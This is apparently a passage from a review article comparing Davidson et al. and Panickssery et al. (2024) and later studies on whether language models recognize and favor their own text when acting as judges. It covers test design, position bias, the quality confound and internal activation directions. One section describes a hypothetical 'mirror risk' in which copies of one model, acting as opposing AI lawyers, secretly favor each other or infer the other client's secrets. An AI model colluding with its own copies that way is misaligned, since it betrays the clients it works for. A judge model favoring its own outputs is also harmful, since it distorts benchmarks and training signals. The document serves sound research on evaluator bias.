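# Davidson et al. and Panickssery et al. on whether language models recognize and favor their own text

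## The two 2024 papers and the question that divides them

A language model that scores or ranks text is a model judge, also called an "LLM-as-a-judge" or an "LLM evaluator". In 2024 two groups asked whether a model can tell when it is judging its own text, and their answers seem to contradict each other. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that language models can recognize their own summaries and favor them when they act as judges. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) tested ten models in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* and concluded that the models pick whichever answer seems best, no matter which model wrote it.

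The two papers' claims are closer together than that summary suggests. Panickssery and colleagues reported that unmodified models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, have "non-trivial accuracy" at distinguishing their own text from that of other models and people. This means only that some models beat chance, not that they are accurate or that all models can do it. The researchers then trained models further and found a linear correlation between how well a model recognizes its own text and how strongly it prefers that text. They were fairly careful about the cause. They said the hypothesis that recognition produces the preference "resists straightforward confounders", meaning that it survived the rival explanations they checked.

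Davidson and colleagues found "no empirical evidence of general or consistent self-recognition" in any of their ten models. This rules out a model that picks out its own answers across most questions and against most rivals, but not one that succeeds on some questions or against some rivals. A few models chose their own answer more than 90% of the time on selected questions, and several stayed above 50% on average in every version of the main test. The group doubted that recognition explained these successes, because other models kept choosing answers from stronger models and so scored well below the 50% expected from guessing.

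Taken literally, both claims could be true, since some models may beat chance on news summaries while no model recognizes its own text in general. The papers' disagreement over why a model picks its own text, when it does, is harder to resolve.

Panickssery and colleagues posted their preprint in April 2024, and the paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. Davidson and colleagues posted theirs in July, and it came out that November in the *Findings* volume of EMNLP 2024, a conference on language processing. Davidson and colleagues call the other paper "concurrent work" and answer its preprint in a single paragraph. They disagree with it about preference, saying they do not see models display "general self-preference". They suggest that the other study's summarization task, its smaller set of models or different model versions might explain the difference.

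Later researchers have mostly read the two papers as conflicting. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, cited the papers' "contradictory interpretations" as the reason for their own study, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also presents them as conflicting. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) tries to reconcile them by saying that Panickssery and colleagues used "self-recognition" to mean telling one's own outputs from others', while Davidson and colleagues used it to mean knowledge of the self. This seems only partly right. Davidson and colleagues do write that a subject needs a sense of "self" relative to others, and they cite the mirror test, in which researchers put a dot on an animal's forehead and watch whether its behavior at the mirror changes. But their experiment scores whether a model picks its own answer from a list, which is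 much the same ability that Panickssery and colleagues measured.

### Why each group asked

Panickssery and colleagues were worried about bias in models used as judges. Developers use these judges to compare systems on benchmarks and in training. In reward modeling, a model's scores become the signal that trains another model. In constitutional AI, a model criticizes and ranks outputs against a set of written principles, and in self-refinement it revises its own drafts using its own comments. In all of these uses, the same model may both write and judge the text. A judge that favors its own text would inflate its own ranking on a benchmark, and in training it would reward text for resembling its own.

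Davidson and colleagues had a different worry, which they call "mirror risks". They expect a small number of companies to supply the models behind many AI agents, so two parties to a dispute might well rely on copies of the same model. In their example, two copies of an AI lawyer represent opposite sides of a conflict. The copies are identical except that each has only its own client's secrets. Once one copy recognizes this, it can simulate what the other will do next, or try to work out the other client's secrets from their exchanges. It might also begin to favor the other copy without telling its client, a concern for which Davidson and colleagues cite the self-preference result of Panickssery and colleagues. Privilege and conflict-of-interest rules forbid human lawyers from doing this sort of thing, but no comparable rules constrain the copies in the example.

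Because of this worry, Davidson et al. wanted a test that outsiders could run using only a model's outputs, since companies rarely release the internals of their best models. They borrowed from the security questions that banks use to check a customer's identity, such as "What was the name of your kindergarten teacher?" In their version, a model writes a prompt designed to elicit an answer that would reveal whether it came from the same model.

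The negative result is only partly reassuring for the lawyer's clients. Davidson and colleagues say that even limited self-recognition would raise mirror risks, and that a model could feasibly identify itself with high accuracy by asking a series of well-chosen questions. An agent might have time to ask several such questions during a long negotiation.

### Recognition and preference can come apart

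Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell text it generated from text by other models or humans. It does not imply an inner sense of self. These tests do not involve memory either, since the model sees the text in a fresh conversation with no record of having written it. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a collection of tests of model cognition, describes the task as "amnesic authorship attribution" because the model can rely only on statistical regularities in the wording. The task is similar to finding an old unsigned page and deciding from the style that you wrote it.

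Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text above other text and, where researchers have measured quality, above what that quality warrants. Panickssery and colleagues include the stricter second condition when they describe the bias as a judge scoring its own outputs higher than texts that human annotators consider equally good.

A model can recognize its own text without favoring it, or favor it without recognizing it. A teacher may recognize her own old essay in a pile and still give it the mark it deserves, and a model could in principle do the same. Conversely, a model that writes in short sentences and rates short sentences highly will favor its own text over a rival's long-winded version of equal merit, even without any information about who wrote either.

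A judge's belief about who wrote something can change its score, even if the belief comes from a label and the judge has recognized nothing. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models score selections on a task with no correct answer, to avoid the differences in style that come with generated text. When the judges did not know whose selection they were scoring, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after the researchers controlled for selection quality and the judge's severity. When quality was equal and the selections were labeled, the judges raised the scores of those labeled as their own and lowered the scores of those labeled as another's, whatever the true source. The experiment leaves open whether a judge can form a belief about authorship from the text alone, which would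 require self-recognition.

### How the tests work

In a pairwise test, the model sees two texts, one of which it wrote. The researcher asks either which text the model wrote (recognition) or which is better (preference). Random guessing picks the model's own text 50% of the time from two texts, 33% from three and 20% from five, so raw scores from lists of different lengths are not comparable.

In a single-text test, the model is shown one text and asked whether it wrote it, or asked to rate it. The baseline accuracy for recognition depends on the mix of texts. Bai and colleagues used equal numbers of texts from ten models, so only one text in ten came from the model under test. A model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time, which is better than a model with 85% accuracy. In a single-text test, a model that is reluctant to claim authorship can also look like one that cannot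 detect it. The pairwise test avoids this problem by making the model choose between two texts.

Forcing a choice introduces position bias, a model's tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in the list. Davidson and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus leaned toward the last answer and Llama 3 8B strongly toward the first. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and average the results. A model that always picks the first text then scores exactly 50%, which is fair because its answers carry no information about authorship.

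Averaging can also hide a real ability, as a simple model in the same paper makes clear. Suppose that the pull of a model's own text exceeds the pull of the rival text by *d*, that standing in the favored position adds *b*, and that independent random noise with a variance of 1 blurs the pull of each text. The chance that the model picks its own text is then

Φ((*d* + *b*)/√2) when its own text is in the favored position, and

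Φ((*d* − *b*)/√2) when the rival's text is,

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. Take *d* = 1. With no position bias the model picks its own text 76% of the time. With a strong bias of *b* = 3 it does so 99.8% of the time in one order and 8% in the other, for an average of 54%. The pull toward its own text hasn't changed, but most of the evidence for it has gone. A score near 50% may mean that the model cannot tell the texts apart, or that position drowned out what it could tell.

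Researchers can test a model unmodified, as it was released, or fine-tune it first. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples, such as pairs of summaries with the model's own marked as the right answer. It is useful for questions of cause because a researcher can raise one ability and see whether something else rises with it. But it shows what a model can learn, which may differ from what the released version does. Panickssery and colleagues found their linear correlation by fine-tuning. The EPFL group did no fine-tuning, so their results are relevant to the claim about unmodified models but have little relevance to the correlation.

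### The quality confound

The most serious problem for both papers is the quality confound, meaning that a model may choose its own text because the text is better, not because the model recognizes it. Self-recognition will then seem to be present in strong models and absent in weak ones.

An invented example shows how this happens, and how to detect it. Models A and B each answer the same questions, and each then picks, from every pair of answers, the one it takes to be its own. A is the better writer, and its answer is the better one in 80% of the pairs. The pair sum is the rate at which A chooses its own text over B's plus the rate at which B chooses its own over A's. (Neither paper uses this name.)

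| What both judges do (invented figures) | A chooses its own | B chooses its own | Pair sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better text | 80% | 20% | 1.0 |
| Recognize their own text 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |

A's score is the same in the first two rows, so testing only A would not show whether it had recognized its text or just picked the better answer. B's score distinguishes the two cases. If both judges apply the same standard, they choose the same text in every pair, so the rates at which they choose their own add up to 1, even if one model wins most of the pairs. More generally, the pair sum minus 1 equals the share of pairs in which both models choose their own text, minus the share in which both choose the other's. A sum above 1 therefore means that in at least some pairs, both models picked their own text.

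Real judges may well use both quality and recognition. Suppose A and B judge by quality on a random half of the pairs and by recognition on the rest. A still scores 80% and B scores 50%, so the sum is 1.3. B's 50% alone would look like guessing, although B is using recognition half of the time.

A pair sum clearly above 1 rules out the explanation that both models applied one shared standard of quality, but it doesn't prove recognition. If A writes and prefers bullet points while B writes and prefers flowing prose, each will choose its own text and the sum will exceed 1, even if neither uses any information about authorship. A low sum doesn't rule out recognition either, because strong position bias pulls both rates toward 50%.

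Davidson and colleagues favor that explanation. They found that weaker models chose the answers of stronger ones and stronger models chose their own, which resembles the first row of the table. The pattern was broadly the same when they asked the models for their preferred answer without mentioning authorship. But they had no independent measure of answer quality. They inferred it partly from the models' order of preference, which resembled public leaderboards with the clear exception of GPT-4. They say the explanation "remains conjecture".

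Later work on self-preference has tried to measure and account for response quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures bias as the difference between the score a judge gives its own response and a "gold" judgment that stands in for the response's true quality. This measure is only as reliable as the gold judgments. A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because the problem is too hard for it, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for an equally poor answer from another model of similar ability. Only the excess counts as self-preference, and a judge that errs only because the problem is too hard should show none.

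## Choice tests on unmodified models, and why the results differ

Both groups showed a model two texts and asked which one it had written. They differed in the kind of text they used, what they compared the model's text against, and how they scored answers.

### The summary test

Panickssery and colleagues tested three chat models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They sampled 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include a human-written summary of every article. Each model then wrote its own summaries, which were one sentence of no more than 30 words for XSUM and three or four "highlights" of under 20 words each for CNN/DailyMail.

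The researchers removed the most obvious giveaways by deleting openings such as "Here are some highlights from the article", removing bullet points and numbering, and making the punctuation and capitalization match the human summaries. In the pairwise test, a model received the article, its own summary and a summary by another model or a human, and had to answer "1" or "2".

Panickssery et al. measured the probability the model gave to each option, rather than recording only its answer, and averaged it over both orders of the summaries. If GPT-4 gave its own summary a probability of 70% in one order and 60% in the other, it scored 0.65 for that pair. In a second version of the prompt, they asked the model which summary it preferred.

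GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy. The weaker models did much worse. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from human ones but failed completely against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 struggled against GPT-4. The table gives each model's average scores. GPT-4's two recognition scores average 0.71, slightly below the 73.5% above.

| Model and collection | Recognition, scored by probability | Recognition, scored by answer | Preference, scored by probability |
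|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 0.672 | 0.694 | 0.705 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 0.747 | 0.787 | 0.912 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 0.535 | 0.560 | 0.582 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 0.481 | 0.459 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 0.514 | 0.503 | 0.511 |
| Llama 2, CNN/DailyMail | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.505 |

The "scored by answer" column is calculated from counts in the preprint by Panickssery and colleagues. A pair counts as half right if the model changed its choice when the order changed.

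Panickssery et al. conclude that all three models favor their own text, but in their table only GPT-4 shows a strong preference. Llama 2 scores close to 0.5, which means almost no preference, and GPT-3.5 preferred its rivals' summaries on CNN/DailyMail. Davidson et al.'s report of no "general self-preference" therefore conflicts more with Panickssery et al.'s conclusion than with their data.

Recognition was worse in the single-text version, where only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance. GPT-4 had a strong bias against identifying any text as its own, and its average confidence that it was the author stayed below 0.2 for every source. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had the opposite bias, with averages above 0.7 for every source, including the human summaries.

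### The security-question test

Davidson and colleagues ran a four-step test on ten models: three sizes of Claude 3, two sizes of Llama 3, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B and Cohere's Command R+.

1. Each model wrote 500 security questions. After removing duplicates, the researchers sampled 300 from each model.
2. All ten models answered the sampled questions without knowing their purpose. They did this three times: with no length limit, with a limit of 100 words and with a limit of 250.
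3. The researchers filtered out answers in which a model named itself or its maker. This left between 50 and 200 usable questions from each model.
4. Each model saw a question with two, three or five answers, always including its own, and replied with the letter of the one it thought it had written. The letter was the only output that counted.

The questions ranged from requests for details of the model's last stadium concert to counting the letter "e" in a sentence. Many were meant to exploit arbitrary choices, for example by having the model pick any entity and describe three of its attributes. Such questions have no correct answer, but a model with information about its own habits could probably identify its own choice.

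To compare lists of different lengths, the researchers assumed that a model draws a random score for each answer from a bell curve, which is shifted by some amount *X* for its own answer, and picks the answer with the highest score. The accuracy on a list of five determines *X*, which gives the accuracy to expect on a list of two. For many models the converted accuracies were close together. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B did better on longer lists than this method predicts, while GPT-4 and Mixtral did worse.

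Models recognized their answers to their own questions no better than their answers to other models' questions. This counts against the security-question idea, which relied on models writing questions that would help them recognize their own answers.

High scores often coincided with preambles and refusals. Llama 3 70B tends to compliment the user or express excitement before it answers. Claude 3 Opus often gives a "soft" refusal, saying that an AI system can't help and then helping anyway. The researchers had GPT-4 label every answer for preambles and refusals. The table shows the results for six of the models with the 100-word limit.

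| Model | Neither habit | With preamble | With refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Command R+ | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

A model that identifies its own text by the preamble has still recognized it, in the sense used here, but this recognition is shallow and a simple filter could prevent it. Panickssery and colleagues had already removed such openings from their summaries, so GPT-4's success on summaries can't be due to preambles.

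It is also unclear whether these habits count against the quality explanation. A refusal is usually a worse answer than a helpful one, so choosing it suggests recognition. But for the concert question, the best answer may well be to admit never having been to a concert.

Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus beat chance even without either habit, by several times the 0.03 margin of error. Their advantage was smaller with no length limit, when they scored 0.58 and 0.57 respectively.

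### Checks on the quality explanation

Davidson and colleagues checked their view that the models were picking the best answer in two ways. They first used the preference prompt mentioned earlier, which made some individual scores more extreme but did not change the overall pattern.

Matching answers to the two prompts are ambiguous for strong models, because a model that recognized its own text and preferred it for that reason would also give them. The weak models are more informative because they chose stronger models' answers under both prompts, which neither recognition nor favoritism toward their own text would produce.

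In the other check, the researchers hid the question and paired answers to different questions. Many models' scores moved toward 0.5, most noticeably those of Llama 3 8B. A model that recognized its text by a general style, such as frequent use of lists, should still have some success in this check. Judging which answer is better becomes much harder when the questions differ, so the result favors the quality explanation. However, a model might also recognize its answer by working out what it would have said to the question, which is also impossible when the question is hidden.

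The researchers conjecture that this happens because, for a language model, "self is best". Developers train chat models on human or AI judgments of which response is better, so a model learns to produce the responses that score highest. When the model is later asked which answer it wrote, the highest-scoring answer looks most like something it would write, even if it couldn't have written anything that good. The researchers expected this to affect weaker models most.

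This doesn't explain why different companies' models favor the same answers, so the group also assumed that large pools of human raters have similar tastes and therefore push all the models toward similar standards. Both parts of the explanation are plausible, but the experiments can't test either one because they didn't vary how a model was trained.

### Weak models against strong ones

In both papers, weaker models fail to recognize their own text when it is paired with a stronger model's, though they fail in somewhat different ways. Llama 2 scored near 50% on summaries, as if it were guessing, whereas the weaker models in the security-question test often fell well below 50%. GPT-3.5 also did this on summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, it chose its own summary in both orders for 15% of pairs and its rival's for 23%. For the rest, its answer changed with the order of the summaries.

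St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, later found that accuracy also depended on relative strength in a larger set of models. It was almost perfect when a model's text was paired with a weaker model's text, and below chance when it was paired with a stronger model's.

If GPT-4 was choosing by quality in the summary test, it should have picked its own summary over Llama 2's more often than over GPT-3.5's, since Llama 2 was the weakest of the three models. In the pairwise version it did not. This is only weak evidence against the quality explanation, because in the single-text version on XSUM, GPT-4 did distinguish its own summaries from Llama 2's more easily than from GPT-3.5's, with scores of 0.64 and 0.53.

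The pair sum is a more direct test for recognition. Davidson and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's about 30% of the time. The pair sum is 0.88 + 0.30 = 1.18. Each rate has a standard error below 0.03, so chance is unlikely to explain the excess over 1.

But the excess could arise with no recognition at all if the weaker judge is noisier. Suppose that both models use the same standard of quality. Opus applies it perfectly and finds its own answer better in 88% of pairs. GPT-3.5 applies it in 53% of pairs and guesses in the other 47%. GPT-3.5 then chooses its own answer in

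0.53 × 12% + 0.47 × 50% ≈ 30%

of pairs, which matches the observed rate. The rule that judges with a shared standard have a pair sum of 1 holds only if they apply it equally reliably. Noise in the weaker judge pushes the sum up, and noise in the stronger judge pushes it down.

GPT-3.5 could plausibly have guessed this often, since it reversed its choices even more often in the summary test. The same problem affects an argument by Panickssery and colleagues, who cited pairs of models whose preferences for their own text sum to more than 1 as indirect evidence that models favor their own text more than its quality warrants. If GPT-4 nearly always chooses its own summary and Llama 2 nearly always chooses by position, the sum will be well above 1 even though Llama 2 has no preference for its own text. The human ratings they also collected are a better check on whether the preference exceeds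 quality.

### How much position bias hides

Panickssery and colleagues found that when they swapped the order of the two texts, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%, averaged over the recognition and preference prompts. Llama 2 was therefore choosing mostly by position, which could have hidden an ability to recognize its own text, especially a weak one. By the position-bias formula given earlier, a model with a pull of *d* = 0.5 toward its own text picks that text 64% of the time when it has no position bias. With a bias of 3, it does so 99% of the time in one order and 4% in the other, which averages to about 52%. With only a few hundred pairs, this model would be hard to distinguish from one choosing at random.

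Some of the lost evidence can be recovered by looking only at pairs where the model picks the same text in both orders. If the noise is independent each time, this imaginary model switches texts in about 96% of pairs when the order is swapped. In the rest, it picks its own text about 86% of the time, because only a large difference between the texts can overcome the bias. Davidson and colleagues saw something similar in real models, which tended to be more accurate when they chose the position they usually favored less. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, leaned toward the last answer but was right more often when it chose the first.

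The preprint's counts suggest that Llama 2 had little self-recognition ability for position bias to hide. On XSUM, it chose its own summary in both orders for 8.7% of pairs and the rival's for 8.1%, an almost even split. On CNN/DailyMail, it reversed its choice almost every time the order changed, which left too few consistent choices to examine. GPT-4's consistent choices were right 78% of the time on XSUM and 96% on CNN/DailyMail. Position bias seems to have lowered GPT-4's scores, but it probably doesn't explain Llama 2's failure.

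Davidson and colleagues also found that position bias changes with the number of answers and grows with their combined length. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no bias with two answers but strongly favored the last ones with three or five. A single correction can't remove a bias that varies in this way, and comparisons between models with different biases are not entirely fair.

### Explanations for the disagreement

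Davidson and colleagues named the short, structured outputs of the summary test as a possible reason the results differ, in addition to the task, the number of models and the model versions.

The number of models can't be the main reason, because both papers tested versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and their scores still differ. GPT-4 was the best recognizer in the summary test, but in Davidson and colleagues' test with the 100-word limit it scored only 0.52 on answers that had no preamble or refusal, and 0.40 without a limit. The versions may matter more. Davidson and colleagues list GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Panickssery and colleagues write "GPT-4". Neither group compared several versions of the same model. Davidson and colleagues also say they could not know whether companies changed the closed models during the study.

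In *Turing Mirror*, a 2023 hackathon report, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Lutz and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 write new fables with the same morals as 189 human-written ones. Each model then tried to pick out its own fable from pairs shown in both orders. After a correction for position bias, GPT-3.5 picked its own fable 98% of the time against a human's and 81% of the time against another model's. GPT-4 picked its own 35% of the time against other models', and Claude 2 was close to chance. Both 2024 papers cite this experiment as conflicting with the summary results, because GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on fables but worse on summaries.

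The fable scores don't fit a simple version of the quality explanation either, because GPT-4 was the stronger model. Still, the three models' scores against one another imply an average pair sum of only about 1.13, so they seem to have largely chosen the same fables. Perhaps all three associated the same features with AI-written fables, and GPT-3.5's fables matched those features best. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues similarly suggest that newer models imitate human writing better and so leave fewer signs of their origin.

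St. Amand and colleagues later tested the effect of the task directly, using summaries, conversations, answers to safety questions and computer code. Accuracy varied substantially with the kind of text. It also depended on whether a model was given one text or two, and whether the text appeared in the user's message or as the model's own earlier reply. Bai and colleagues used only single texts, so that format may also partly explain their negative result.

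The effect of length has been only partly tested. Davidson et al. found that their word limits changed individual scores but not the overall pattern. The Llama models did better with shorter answers, and Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet did better with longer ones. But even the 100-word limit allowed answers more than three times as long as an XSUM summary, and the questions did not require a common format.

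Another likely cause, which Davidson and colleagues did not mention, is the use of human-written alternatives. Their test had none, whereas the 73.5% figure for GPT-4 includes comparisons with human summaries, which were the easiest for all three models. In the single-text scores on XSUM, GPT-4 reached 0.71 against humans but only 0.53 against GPT-3.5. A model could pick its own summary over a human's just by recognizing machine-written summaries, even if it could not tell its own from another model's. The fable test results also fit this explanation, but St. Amand and colleagues did not vary whether the alternatives were human or machine, so the size of this effect on newer models is unclear.

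Scoring by probability rather than by answer seems to matter little. In the summary test, the two methods' scores never differ by more than 0.04, and GPT-4 scores higher when scored by answer. But we don't know what probabilities would have shown in the security-question test, where the researchers used only the chosen letter.

The remaining difference between the papers is their standard for success, and no experiment can settle which standard is right. For Panickssery and colleagues, a model succeeded if it beat chance, as about half of the models in the security-question test did. Davidson and colleagues were looking for general recognition. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 fall short of that even on the summary test, and GPT-4's success on two collections of news articles is too narrow to show it.

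## Later recognition tests on newer models

Later researchers have mostly used the looser standard of whether a model beats chance. Their results depend heavily on whose text the model must distinguish from its own and on whether it sees one text or two.

### Own text against human text

Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published one such test in July 2024, the same month as the security-question paper. It is part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of models' knowledge about themselves and their circumstances. The model continues the opening of a human-written text and later has to tell its own continuation from the real one. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, report that several larger models could do this but the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 could not. (This is Nina Panickssery,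 not the Arjun Panickssery of the 2024 summary study.) The result supports the summary study's claim that some unmodified models beat chance, but the test only compared a model's text with human text.

*AwarenessBench* includes a version of this task for 18 models, among them GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model is given two continuations, one human and one its own, labeled "Entity 1" and "Entity 2". In one form of the question, it identifies which entity it is. In the other, it is given a second pair and matches each text to an entity, which requires only detecting a difference in style. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50 on every ability in the benchmark, so it must have done better than guessing on this one. But a model could do that by answering only the matching question well, without recognizing its own style.

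Ackerman and Panickssery wanted to know how a model succeeds at such tasks. They tested two versions of Llama 3 8B, using the continuation task and three collections of summaries and similar short answers. One was the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the other was the chat model, which has also had post-training to make it an assistant.

When shown pairs of texts, the chat model picked its own over a human's on all four datasets, and it beat chance against other AI models on every dataset except the continuations. But it was choosing partly by length, and its texts were often longer than the alternatives. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, its success against other AI models mostly disappeared, except against the base model, whose output is sometimes garbled. It could still pick its own text over a human's, though usually less often.

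This supports the idea that human-written alternatives explain part of the difference between the 2024 papers' results. The same model appears to recognize its own text when the alternative was written by a person, as in much of the summary test, but its results are close to those of Davidson et al. when the alternative was written by another AI model.

Trimming may also have removed some real knowledge. The base model used length too, but it attributed the longer text to someone else even though its own summaries were longer. The chat model got the direction right, perhaps because post-training had given it information about how long its answers usually are.

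The researchers also checked whether the chat model was picking whichever text was more predictable to it. Its own continuation was more predictable in 99% of pairs with human text, so this rule would have worked almost perfectly on those pairs. The model doesn't seem to have used it, since the correlation between predictability and the model's choices did not exceed 0.16 in any comparison.

With single texts, the researchers compared how probable "yes" was after the model's own text and after someone else's. They counted a success whenever "yes" was more probable after the model's own text, even if both probabilities were low.

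| Dataset (own text against human text) | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| XSUM summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Dolly summaries and answers | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model did modestly better than chance on every dataset except Dolly. Its result on XSUM depended on seeing the article, and without it the model scored 40.6%, which is worse than guessing. On the longer continuations, its score stayed at about 66% with no context. The model may therefore recognize a one-sentence summary by predicting what it would have written about the article, and a longer text by its style.

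Ackerman and Panickssery take the base model's failure to recognize its own text as evidence that the ability comes from post-training. That seems likely, but base models are also bad at following instructions, so this one might have failed for that reason instead.

### A direction inside the model

The same researchers then looked for the ability in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They took 290 pairs of texts for which the chat model had correctly identified both authors, and averaged the difference in activations between its own texts and the human ones. The result was a vector, or direction, from which they removed anything that reflected only the answer letters or words such as "yes" and "I".

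Adding the vector at around layer 16 made the model claim it had written practically any text, and subtracting it made the model deny practically any text. Removing the vector cut the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. Neither removing nor adding it had much effect on unrelated yes/no questions. Adding the vector only to the words of a text, and not to the model's answer, could also change which of two texts the model claimed to have written.

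The vector can make the model more or less likely to claim a text as its own, but it does so regardless of who wrote the text, so the claims don't become more accurate. Cheerful, conversational texts activate it most, and unpleasant or technical texts activate it least. Because the researchers built it from contrasts with human text, it may represent "sounds like an AI assistant" as much as "sounds like Llama 3 8B".

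### Ten models and a reluctance to say "yes"

Bai and colleagues ran the largest direct test of the 2024 disagreement. Their ten models included GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, in response to prompts such as "Explain the importance of renewable energy in combating climate change." All ten models then judged all the texts, one at a time.

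When the ten models had to pick a text's author from a list of all ten, they were right about 10 to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. On the 500-word texts, 97.7% of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that used only its own texts.

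The models' written reasoning suggests why. They often described GPT and Claude as top-tier and attributed good writing to them. This resembles Davidson and colleagues' explanation that models judge authorship by quality, except that here the models matched quality to a famous name. Lack of knowledge about model names also hindered recognition. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that did not exist yet, and GLM 4.5 answered "Claude" half the time when asked who it was.

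The naming task is a weak test of self-recognition because nine out of ten judgments concerned another model's text, and a model that recognized its own style could still fail if it didn't know its own name.

The yes/no task doesn't involve model names. Mean accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, both below the 90% a model would score by always answering "no". Bai and colleagues interpret this as a failure of self-recognition, but accuracy also depends on how readily a model answers "yes".

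The simple model used earlier for position bias shows how much this matters. Suppose again that a model's own text has an extra pull of *d* = 1, enough to win 76% of pairs without position bias. Shown one text, the model says "yes" if the pull is above some threshold *t*. With one text in ten its own, its accuracy is

0.1 × Φ(1 − *t*) + 0.9 × Φ(*t*).

| Threshold (invented model) | "Yes" to its own texts | "Yes" to others' texts | Accuracy | F1 |
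|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 0.31 |
| *t* = 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 87% | 0.32 |
| *t* = 2.7 | 4% | 0.3% | 90.1% | 0.08 |
| Always "no" | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0 |

The ability is the same in the first three rows. The model's accuracy is highest at a threshold of 2.7, where it is only 0.1 points better than if the model always answered "no". We would therefore expect accuracy below 90% from a model that has a real but moderate ability and sometimes says "yes".

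The last column, F1, is more informative. It combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of a model's own texts that it labels as its own). All ten real models had an F1 below 0.30. This suggests that the models that said "yes" fairly often, such as GLM 4.5, recognized their own texts less well than the invented model does.

The test is much less informative about GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek and Qwen, which almost never said "yes". In one case GPT-5 reasoned that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". That caution would lower its F1 score whether or not it could recognize its own text. Bai and colleagues report that these four models had high precision and attribute this to their answering "no" to nearly everything. But caution alone doesn't raise precision, because a model that claimed texts at random would be right one time in ten,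 however rarely it claimed one. If the models' few claims were mostly right, that would hint at recognition, though there were probably too few to be strong evidence.

On balance, the study supports Davidson and colleagues. These models showed no general ability to identify their own text among texts by other AI models, and giving them the list of candidates in advance barely helped. But the study doesn't show that they would fail to pick out their own text from a pair.

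### Information that does not reach the answer

In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) study the gap between models' ability to recognize their own text in a pair and their ability to recognize it alone. Earlier work had found that models succeed with pairs. The researchers confirm that three unmodified models of about 8 billion parameters fail with single texts, with average accuracy of 39% for Qwen3 and 49% for both Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek model.

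Some of this gap comes from the test format alone. With equal numbers of its own and others' texts, the hypothetical model above would classify at most 69% of single texts correctly, compared with 76% of pairs. With a threshold of 2.5, it would rarely identify a text as its own, and its single-text score would fall to 53%.

Zhou and colleagues propose that a model's internal state distinguishes its own text from others', but that the model loses this distinction when it turns that state into a word. To test this, they recorded the final layer's activations for texts of known authorship and found the main directions in which each group varied. They then assigned each new text to the group whose directions fitted it better, and edited the model's internal state so that the model gave the matching answer. Average accuracy rose to 83%, 66% and 88%.

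These scores measure the classifier's performance, since the editing only makes the model repeat the classifier's decision. They show that the activations contain information about style, but not that the model recognizes its own text. The researchers found that Qwen3's activations also separate human text from ChatGPT's, though Qwen3 wrote neither.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a more telling internal difference between how models process their own text and how they process other models' text. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its prediction for the next word over many options and low when it is confident. Five chat models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, answered the same 20 prompts, and each model read all five sets of answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers.

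This can't be because one model's answers were more predictable than the rest, since all five models would then have been most confident on those answers.

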